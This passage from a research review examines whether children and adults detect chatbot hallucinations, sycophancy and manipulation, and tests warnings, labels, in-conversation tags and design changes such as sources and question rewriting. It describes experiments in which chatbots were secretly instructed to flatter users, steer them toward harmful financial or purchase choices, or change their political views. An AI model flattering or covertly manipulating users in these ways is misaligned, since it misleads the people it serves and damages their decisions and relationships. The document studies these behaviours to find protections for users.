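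Children also have to learn that other people may be trying to persuade them. An American Psychological Association task force concluded in 2004 that children under about eight generally don't understand that advertising is meant to persuade. If so, a six-year-old is unlikely to recognize a chatbot's sales pitch.

By their teens, many people are quite cynical about companies. Common Sense Media's *Research Reveals Teens' Distrust In Tech Companies and AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that 64% of 1,045 Americans surveyed, aged 13 to 18, said tech companies can't be trusted to care about their well-being. But this general awareness may not help in a conversation. Adults understand advertising too, and more than three-quarters of those who used the book-selling chatbot reported no bias. Understanding persuasion could therefore explain differences between six-year-olds and teenagers better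 than differences between teenagers and adults.

A third explanation is that young adolescents care a lot about being accepted, which could make a chatbot's warmth unusually attractive to them. The children preferred the friend-like chatbot more strongly than the parents did, which seems to support this. But according to the study's research questions, the parents were choosing with their child in mind, so they may have been cautious about a chatbot they would have liked for themselves.

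Comparing children of different ages avoids that problem but gives the theory only weak support. Younger children trusted the friend-like chatbot slightly more than older ones did (a correlation of about −0.15 with age). But they also liked the plain chatbot more than older children did and found it more helpful, so they may have given higher ratings in general. All the children were between 11 and 15, which is too narrow a range for age to make much difference.

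Loneliness may matter more than age. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 22% of AI users who found it hard to make friends sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do, compared with 8% of those who made friends easily. In the Reddit discussions of ChatGPT, some isolated adults also valued its affirmation.

Minors are also likely to miss errors simply because they know less. Wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more than experienced ones, and a 13-year-old is inexperienced in nearly every subject. This would make hallucinations harder for them to catch even if their judgment were as good as an adult's, but it would not explain a weakness for flattery.

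### Teenagers who do as well as adults

Some teenagers are skeptical. In the experiment on friend-like chatbots, 27 of the 284 children didn't want to talk to either chatbot. A respondent to the 2026 survey thought adults were more gullible, at least about AI videos: "I have to tell my mom it's fake a lot." Most young AI users (77%) said they usually try to answer a question themselves before using AI, although only 65% of daily users said so.

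Adults often accept wrong AI answers too. The Estonian students accepted about half of ChatGPT's wrong answers, while the adults in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment accepted about 80% of the wrong answers they got when they asked the AI. The comparison is unfair to the adults, because the students had to decide explicitly whether to use each answer, which probably made them think harder. Still, it gives no reason to think that people just out of childhood are unusually credulous. A bill that presumes a risk is hidden from anyone under 18 needs some age cutoff, but these results don't suggest that recognition improves suddenly at 18.

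A fair comparison would give minors and adults the same chatbot and the same errors. Of the experiments above, only the robot experiment directly compared how much children and adults followed wrong answers, and none of its children were older than nine. The claim that teenagers recognize less than adults rests mainly on general theories of development and on comparisons between different tasks.

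### The difficulty of testing flattery on minors

None of these experiments measured whether minors recognize sycophancy or manipulation. Clerc and colleagues state that detecting sycophancy was outside the scope of their workshop and measures. The surveys don't measure this recognition either, because children can't report flattery they didn't notice.

A realistic test would require researchers to flatter or manipulate children without telling them. Adults can consent to a study that may conceal its purpose, but a child also needs a parent's consent and may not understand what they are agreeing to. Explaining the deception afterward might not undo its effect. Even among adults, many who had kept a sponsored book still wanted it after the researchers explained the trick. Similarly, a child praised by a chatbot for cutting off a friend might not fully believe a researcher who says the praise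 was fake.

Researchers' methods for protecting minors also limit what the studies can show. Kim and colleagues had children read a conversation about someone else's problem, so the chatbot never addressed them directly. To protect students' privacy, Clerc and colleagues didn't collect their conversations, so they can't tell what follow-up questions the students asked. Abdelghani and colleagues watched what students typed and could block anything unsuitable. At Internet Matters, adult researchers posed as a 12-year-old boy and a 15-year-old girl and talked to three chatbots over 17 days, which showed what the chatbots would tell a child but not what a child would have noticed.

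With parents' consent, researchers could run a milder test by showing teenagers two replies to a trivial request, such as one for comments on a drawing, and asking whether either reply seemed insincere. Shi and colleagues tested young adults in much the same way.

Such a test would show whether teenagers can see flattery when they look for it, but not whether they notice it in a chatbot they have used for months. *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (Frattone and Ruggeri, 2025) describes a lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, who say ChatGPT went from homework assistant to trusted companion during the about seven months he used it. Researchers can't ethically reproduce a relationship like that, but they could study existing conversations if families and companies agreed to share them.

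## Whether general warnings and lessons change what users do

Many chatbots always display a notice that they can make mistakes, and most proposals for labels and lessons would give users more of the same kind of information. All of these are meant to raise general awareness, on the assumption that people who know about a failure will notice or resist it. Tests of that assumption have given different results for false answers, flattery and political persuasion.

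### From seeing a warning to acting on it

Psychologists developed their theory of warnings by studying labels on ordinary products. In the version associated with Michael Wogalter, a person has to notice a warning, understand it, believe it, feel that it applies to them, and then act on it. If they stop at any step, the warning doesn't change what they do. If four in five of the people who reach each step get past it, only about a third (0.8⁵ = 33%) act on the warning.

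The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is easy to understand, and most people believe it. Acting on it is harder because it gives users no reason to suspect the particular answer they are reading, and checking that answer means looking something up, which is often the work they hoped to avoid.

Todkar (2026) points out in *The Transparency Trap* that AI disclaimers often use the same words whatever the topic or risk, and that people who see a message repeatedly start to treat it as background, which researchers call habituation. A notice that appears under both a pancake recipe and a drug dose also doesn't help users decide which to check.

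Todkar's own survey had only 52 respondents, so it is weak evidence about where a disclaimer should go. Respondents rated how much "the disclaimer" had influenced them at 3.26 out of 5 when it was in a banner at the top, and at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer. People evidently can't report such influence reliably, so experiments that measure what they do or decide are more informative.

### Notices about mistakes

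Most people who see a notice that AI makes mistakes already know this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking its output, about three-quarters said they did so at least some of the time.

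People who knew that generative AI makes mistakes didn't necessarily distrust it. Compared with otherwise similar people who were unfamiliar with it, very familiar people had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes and 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results.

The survey, by researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, also asked people to highlight wording they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. People disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to advice to check the results, though they may still ignore a notice they like.

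In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this warning in a randomized trial. Medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and only some of them saw the warning. According to Blanchard and colleagues, it did not significantly change how far students followed ChatGPT's advice. The students probably already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so the warning may have added little.

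A disclaimer did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment in which 400 people got a language model's help with law school admission questions or with estimating numbers from images. On the admission questions, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen made people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice ("appropriate reliance"), and didn't significantly increase the time they took. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of, or leaving out its direct answer, made people accept less wrong advice but didn't improve appropriate reliance overall.

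The disclaimer did not bring the same improvement on the estimates. Perhaps a reminder to be careful helps more with a logic question, which people can work through again, than with an estimate they have no good way to check. People's confidence was also a poor guide, since it generally rose more when they had decided wrongly whether to rely on the model.

Warnings can also reduce trust in AI without reducing the influence of a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments in which a total of 1,223 people read a misleading AI-written article. One group first received a message designed to discredit AI as a source. These people trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced their reasoning about as much as everyone else's. A simple disclaimer had no effect either.

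Correcting the article's claims did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the earlier message eliminated that influence. The correction gave readers something to believe instead, which a warning about the source can't do. But correcting a claim requires knowing that it is false, and a chatbot company that knew an answer was false could fix it.

### Warnings about particular tasks

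Some researchers have tried a method called inoculation, in which people practice answering a weakened version of an argument to help them resist the full version later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. Banas and Rains reviewed many experiments in 2010 and found that inoculation works in a range of settings, and that some of the resistance extends to arguments people hadn't practiced on.

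Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a study in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math, then had them use it for both kinds of task. Students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check the summaries. The warning about math made no significant difference, and few students checked the math.

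Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities, so they may not have believed the warning. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, said the message "wasn't ignored exactly" but was outweighed by competing pressures and by students' trust in AI for certain tasks. Those students had noticed and understood the warning but didn't act on it.

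The effect of a longer lesson also varied by task. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 high-school students who took a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on hallucinations. Afterward, the students took more precautions when looking up current events but barely changed how they looked for citations.

Blanchard and colleagues describe a more promising approach, in which Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail. People then caught more errors and relied on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. This avoids the main weakness of a notice about mistakes, because users learn which answers to suspect. But someone has to know where the system fails, and for chatbots such descriptions could quickly go out of date. For example, a student who learned in 2023 that chatbots are bad at math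 would now check many correct answers.

### Training adults

There is little evidence on whether longer training protects adults. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan can't show whether it does, because all the doctors had taken the course.

Lawyers have had a harsher lesson, because courts publicly punish them for citing cases that AI invented. Scientific American reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who learned that one of his precedents didn't exist, promised not to repeat the mistake, and then, according to one of the justices, cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

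A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,400 cases worldwide in which courts have dealt with AI errors. The number of new decisions grew fast, then leveled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. If lawyers and people representing themselves were using AI more over that time, a steady number of decisions could mean that they were becoming more careful. It could also mean that courts had stopped writing about every fake citation. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many filings used AI.

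A better test would randomly assign adults to a practical course or an unrelated one, then give everyone a mixture of right and wrong answers weeks later. The study of the French workshop came close to this design, but with teenagers.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Users can look up a suspicious citation, but they have no similar way to check praise for how they handled a quarrel. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label could help with this kind of flattery. It used much the same method as the earlier live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattery made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends.

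The researchers recruited people who had been through a dispute of one of four kinds, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each person discussed their own dispute with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The final sample of 2,610 people was divided at random among four versions of the chat window:

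- **No label:** the window had no banner.
- **AI label:** a banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Flattery label:** the banner stated that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Harm label:** the banner repeated the flattery warning and added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The banner stayed above the conversation. Afterward, participants rated the chatbot, how much they had been in the right, and whether they should apologize, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how each labeled group differed from the group with no label, in standard deviations. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

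| | AI label | Flattery label | Harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling "in the right" | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
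| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI label, which resembles the disclosures that some legislators want to require, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, which is unsurprising if people already knew they were talking to a machine. The two more explicit labels made people trust the chatbot a little less, so at least some participants must have read and believed them. But neither reliably changed how people judged their own conduct or whether they meant to make amends.

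The experiment doesn't prove that the labels had no such effect. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to rule out a meaningful benefit only if the whole confidence interval fell short of 0.15 standard deviations. Of the six results, only those for the AI and harm labels on willingness to repair the conflict clearly pass that test. The AI label's result for feeling in the right is on the boundary after rounding. The flattery label's benefit could have been slightly larger than 0.15 on both measures.

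Even so, the largest benefit within any of these intervals, 0.20 standard deviations, would be modest. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points, it would be 0.3 or 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. By comparison, in the earlier live chats, people who had talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who had talked to a critical one.

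The paper's title also overstates the contrast between changed perceptions and unchanged influence. The harm label lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The evidence for the contrast is stronger for willingness to repair the conflict, which barely changed in any group.

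Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the labels would also have made people distrust fair advice. Some participants may also have been in the right, and lowering their confidence would not have been an improvement.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from Marvel and Ju (2026), who used warning labels to try to inoculate people against sycophancy in political discussions. The labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot produced.

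### A warning that reduced political persuasion

However, a general warning can make a clear difference when a chatbot argues against the user. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with the chatbot, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasize one side of an issue.

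People discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. They rated their opinions before and after the conversation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to change people's minds. It argued against each person's starting position, or in a randomly chosen direction if that position was near the middle of the scale.

On average, the warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. The reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale. This is less than 48% of the 8.4-point average shift among people who saw no warning because the researchers calculated the percentage separately for each topic or style of argument, then averaged the results.

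In the second experiment, another group also learned which way the chatbot would argue. This extra information made no detectable difference. The fuller warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. Apparently, it was enough to tell people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them.

The warnings did not significantly lower readers' general trust in generative AI. The flattery labels had nearly the opposite effect, lowering trust in the chatbot without reliably changing its influence. A drop in trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a warning has protected people.

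Some of the reduction may reflect what people were willing to report, because someone who has just read about manipulative chatbots can guess that the researchers hope to see resistance and move the slider less. The first experiment included a choice between two charities with real money involved, but this was only one of five items in its main measure. Everyone also faced a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, so the results don't show whether the warning would have made people resist a balanced chatbot too.

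### Why the results differ

Orchinik and Rand base their warning on the theory that people resist persuasion once they recognize the attempt. The chatbot in their study argued against views that participants held. A flattering chatbot agrees with the user, so even a user who knows it is biased has little desire to resist. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same warning to people whose chatbot argues for what they already believe.

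To resist, people also need knowledge that counters what they are told. Someone who has followed arguments about housing for years can supply the other side once a warning prompts them to, but someone describing a quarrel to a chatbot often can't supply the other person's side, and the chatbot leaves it out. In the book-selling experiment, too, labels did not significantly reduce sales, and buyers knew little about the alternatives beyond what the chatbot had told them. The misleading article lost much of its influence only when readers learned what was wrong with it.

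Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that labels affect how people evaluate a chatbot when they stop to think about it, while flattery influences people by making them feel understood and cared for. Their data fit this suggestion, since none of the labels significantly changed how understood, validated or cared for people felt. But the experiment didn't vary those feelings separately, so it can't show that they caused the influence.

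*Insincere flattery actually works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010) offers a similar explanation from research on human flattery. Chan and Sengupta found that flattery can affect people's behavior even when they recognize it as insincere. They propose that people hold two attitudes at once: a considered judgment that discounts the compliment, and a more automatic liking that doesn't. If chatbots work the same way, someone could rate a chatbot as biased and still feel vindicated by it.

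People may also accept a warning as true of other users but not of themselves. Psychologists have found this pattern with other kinds of influence and call it the third-person effect. Users can easily accept "It may agree with you even when you are wrong" as a general statement, but a user who feels certain of being right will think it doesn't apply this time. The warning then fails at the step in Wogalter's sequence where it has to feel personally relevant. This step is especially hard with flattery because the chatbot has just spent the conversation telling users they are right.

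Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that labels might backfire by making people wrongly think they understand the chatbot, which then leads them to rely on it more. They cite Puppart and Aru in support, but that experiment fits the idea poorly because the Estonian students who read the extra lesson rejected more of ChatGPT's answers.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations with a chatbot in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Even a simulated user who weighed all the evidence correctly could become dangerously confident in an outlandish belief, and telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic did not remove the danger. The simulations show that this is possible, but not how often it happens to real people.

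Over a long conversation, real users can also make the simpler mistake of counting repeated approvals as fresh evidence. The invented chatbot described earlier approves of 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, so one approval should raise a user's confidence in a plan only from 50% to 54%. If the user asks about the same plan ten times and counts each approval separately, the odds that the plan is good grow by a factor of (0.95 / 0.80)¹⁰, or about 5.6, and confidence rises to 85%. But the chatbot may have approved ten times for the same reason, in which case the repetition adds almost nothing. A label that describes the chatbot's general tendency wouldn't correct this mistake.

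### Other effects of warnings

Warnings may protect people by making them use a flattering chatbot less, even if they don't make any one conversation less persuasive. With the flattery label, the average participant's stated likelihood of returning fell by 0.15 standard deviations, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 44th. But participants stated these intentions right after a single chat, and some people value a chatbot's support enough to return anyway.

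A warning can also lead users to reject good advice. In Puppart and Aru's study, the lesson raised students' rejection rate by about 7 percentage points for wrong answers and about 18 for right ones. If those shifts also occurred with a chatbot that gave 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, users would reject about four more wrong answers and about 170 more right ones. The study was small, but the example shows why merely making people suspicious of a mostly reliable chatbot is a bad trade-off. Users lose less good advice if they check the answers they doubt instead of rejecting them.

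Some people trust a system more because it has a disclaimer. One of Todkar's respondents said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its own limits, which increased their confidence. Blanchard and colleagues add that companies that post disclaimers usually also advertise their products as reliable, which may cancel out any caution the disclaimers create.

The experiments also tested warnings under unusually favorable conditions. Participants in the studies of flattery and political persuasion saw a new message during one session, and the researchers measured its effects immediately. A regular user might see the same banner several times a day for a year. Habituation would probably weaken the effect, although people might still remember the point after they stop noticing the banner. Chatbot companies could test this by showing a notice to a random half of new users and comparing how often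 each group opens the linked sources after a week and after six months.

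## Whether warnings during the conversation and changes in design work better

Unlike a banner, a warning during the conversation appears beside a particular message as the user reads it, so the user at least knows which message to check. Two experiments from the second half of 2026 tested such warnings on people whom a chatbot was secretly steering. Other researchers have changed the chatbot's answers, by adding sources or counterarguments or by making the model less likely to agree with the user.

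### Labels that name the tactic

Smith and colleagues had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and concealed a harmful goal. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, it might nudge them toward high-risk decisions. Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of seven to ten messages in which the chatbot wanted them to believe it.

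About half of the users had an ordinary chat window, and the rest had an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the labels. A tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). When users clicked on the reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work on them and identified the hidden incentive behind it.

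People in the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal, while people with DISARM moved 3.3. That is a reduction of 12 points (plausible range about 8 to 16), which equals 78% or half a standard deviation. Orchinik and Rand tested a short warning about political persuasion that cut the shift by about half, though on different topics and with a different chatbot.

People with DISARM also rated the chatbot's advice as more biased, at 5.55 out of 7 compared with 4.30 in the ordinary window. A rating of 4.30 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so many people without labels probably sensed some bias and went along with the chatbot anyway.

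Even with the labels in front of them, DISARM users rarely challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues found such challenges in only 4.6% of the 1,927 messages these users wrote, including one that said, "it feels like you are steering me to only that option". Users disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4% of messages and showed no resistance in 40.5%. People who pushed back less moved further toward the chatbot's goal, but stubborn people may both push back more and be harder to persuade.

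The experiment can't show which part of DISARM protected people. The notice alone may have provided much of the protection, since Orchinik and Rand's warning helped without any labels. Some people may also have moved the slider less to avoid looking gullible. The chatbot was manipulative in every conversation, so we don't know how much good advice people would reject if DISARM mislabeled honest replies.

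### Where the labels came from

Smith and colleagues instructed the chatbot to choose its tactic and hidden incentive before it wrote each reply, and DISARM's interface took its labels from that plan rather than detecting manipulation in the conversation. They did this to test what disclosure does when the labels are accurate. A company that had secretly told its chatbot to push risky investments would be unlikely to publish the chatbot's plans, and a model that had picked up a bias in training might have no such plan.

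An independent product would have to work from the text alone. Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. Two of them labeled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. The 78% reduction is therefore close to a best case for this kind of label.

Cruder manipulation is easier to detect. The cartoon dog that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested in *AI Watchdog* relied on an AI model that read each exchange without access to the chatbot's instructions. In the group that saw its plain warnings, the model flagged about 87% of the ten scripted manipulative messages and wrongly flagged about 23% of the other 18, a d′ of about 1.9 and far better than the participants did. However, the scripted tactics were blatant, such as several warm sentences about one hotel and a single flat one about its rival, and the researchers had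 told the model to look for that kind of imbalance. By contrast, the chatbot in the DISARM study could draw on 17 tactics, and Smith and colleagues had made it subtler after people in a pilot noticed the manipulation.

### Better choices without more flagging

*AI Watchdog* compared five groups of 30 people. Two groups read a briefing on manipulative tactics before they started, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two others got warnings during the conversation that named the suspected tactic and included a question to reflect on. One of these could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

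| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Flagged manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The median flagging rate was zero in every group. Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced how often people followed the steering. The effect was clearest for the overpriced Paris hotel, chosen by 50% of people without help and 13% of those who got this warning.

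The 18-point drop means that people followed the chatbot about two fewer times in ten steered choices. This benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain with 30 people per group, and the spread of the results implies a plausible range of roughly 8 to 28 points. The experiment doesn't show that the warning worked better than the briefings, because the gap of about six points between them could easily be due to chance. The groups were also too small to reveal a modest improvement in flagging, and nobody had to pay for the hotel.

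Several things could explain why people chose better without flagging more. They may have seen no point in flagging what the dog had already barked at, but then they should have reported more manipulation afterward, and they reported slightly less than the group with no help (3.1 against 3.5 out of 7, a difference that could be chance). The interruption may instead have prompted them to look at the hotels' prices and ratings, which would improve their choice whether or not they thought the chatbot was manipulating them. Or the barking may have made them reluctant to accept any suggestion. Comparing how often each group accepted the chatbot's honest suggestions would help separate these explanations.

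Poonsiriwong and colleagues also compared tactics across all five groups and found that the tactic people recognized most often was not the one they resisted most. People flagged 4.0% of the flattering messages and accepted 77.0% of the suggestions that came with them. They were most likely to flag messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread, but they flagged only 14.0% of these and accepted 73.3% of the suggestions. Brand favoritism worked least often, with 29.3% of suggestions accepted. The brand choices were between two named options, which makes comparison easier, so the lower figure may have little to do with the tactic itself.

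### Making people stop and think

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they can accept a system's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested methods such as having people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, these methods reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. But in a later study, in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

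Requiring a written reply didn't clearly help in *AI Watchdog* either. People who had to reply to the warning followed the steering more often than those who could dismiss it, although the nine-point difference could be chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have used up attention that people needed for judging the message. The timing may also have mattered, because people who answer first can compare the AI's judgment with their own, but these participants had already read the recommendation when they had to write. They also had to write about a dozen times in 28 turns, sometimes for a false alarm, and could enter any text to continue.

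More caution can also lead people to ignore good advice, as happened after Puppart and Aru's lesson. Cash rewards and instant feedback worked better in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but a chatbot that could give instant feedback on its own errors could correct them instead.

### Clues inside the answer

Most chatbot answers come with an explanation, and many come with links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how each affects people's reliance on the answers. They gave 308 Americans eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts, each with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

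If disagreeing with Theta counts as flagging its answer, the results also give a d′ for each kind of answer.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good safeguard should. People without sources agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, which is why the table shows negative values. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible. Sources improved people's judgment from worse than guessing to slightly better.

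Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta's answer was wrong, people ended up with the right one 37.0% of the time if they clicked on a source, compared with 24.2% if they didn't. Even after clicking, they still accepted Theta's error nearly two-thirds of the time. Those who clicked may also have been more careful anyway, and the links were unusually good, since all worked and were relevant to the question.

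Visible contradictions helped too. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 false explanations contained a contradiction, and Kim and colleagues had not put them there on purpose, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

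The best design depends on how often the chatbot is right. People caught the most errors when they saw sources without an explanation, but they also rejected more correct answers than when they saw both. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did here, they would answer about 71 questions in 100 correctly with sources alone and 77 with sources and an explanation. Sources alone would do better only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time.

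A chatbot can also admit doubt in words, and people respond strongly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Such wording protects people only if the chatbot hedges more when it is wrong. Otherwise it makes them reject good and bad answers alike. Kim and colleagues, who tested uncertainty wording in an earlier experiment, note that some kinds have helped people rely on AI appropriately and others haven't.

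### Arguments for and against

A chatbot's explanation usually gives reasons only for its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried adding reasons the answer might be wrong. They recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge whether answers to math, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

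Each participant saw one of five versions. One showed the answer alone. Two showed the reasoning text that the model produced before answering, either in full or as a summary. The last two added either an argument that the answer was right or arguments for and against it.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
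| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning were correct as often as those who saw the two-sided version (60.4% of the time) and had a slightly higher d′, which measures that ability. The two-sided arguments mainly made people more cautious, so they accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones than people who saw the full reasoning.

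The results also don't clearly show that explanations create false trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share ranged from 40.9% with the two-sided arguments to 47.3% with no explanation. With only 25 people and about 100 wrong answers in each group, most of these differences could be chance. People who saw the one-sided argument did accept wrong answers most often, which fits Kim and colleagues' larger experiment.

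Two-sided arguments are still worth testing further, especially against flattery. They show users the case against their own position, which a flattering reply leaves out and users would otherwise have to think of themselves.

### Removing the hazard before warning about it

Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard from a product. If they can't, they try to put a guard between the hazard and the user, and they rely on a warning only for the danger that remains. A warning works only when the user heeds it, but a food processor that won't run with its lid off protects even someone who has never read the label.

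Under this order, a company whose chatbot secretly pushes products would first delete the sales instructions. It would then add a guard, which could be a second system that blocks manipulative replies or a neutral comparison table like the one that almost eliminated models' recommendations of overpriced sponsored flights. Labeling the replies would come last.

DISARM's labels require access to the chatbot's plan, and anyone with that access could probably stop the reply instead. Smith and colleagues suggest that future systems interrupt manipulation before it reaches the user. They also worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave. Labels make more sense when an outside group runs the detector and can't change the chatbot, but then the group has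 to detect the manipulation from the text.

Hallucinations fit the order less well, because developers don't know how to remove all of them, and blocking every doubtful answer would also block many correct ones. Sources and expressions of doubt will therefore remain useful even if models become much more accurate.

### Turning statements into questions

Developers have more control over sycophancy. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested a change that requires no retraining and no effort from the user. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

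The researchers wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that asserted the claim or its opposite, with openings such as "I believe…" or "I am convinced…". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded, and two AI graders scored the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

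Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored much higher. Scores rose further when the user sounded more certain or spoke in the first person. Part of the gap comes from the measure itself, because a model can't agree too readily with an opinion the user hasn't expressed.

The researchers then had the models turn statements into questions. In the one-step version, the model restated the user's message as a question and then answered it. In the two-step version, a separate model wrote the question and passed it on, so the answering model never saw the original statement. For comparison, another version told the model to respond "without being sycophantic". The statistical results convert to the following odds of a higher sycophancy score, where 1 means no improvement.

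| Change | Odds of a higher score |
|---|---|
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
| One-step rewriting | 0.38 |
| Two-step rewriting | 0.19 |

Both kinds of rewriting worked better than the instruction. The two-step version probably worked best because it hid the user's opinion from the model, which could still see it in the one-step version.

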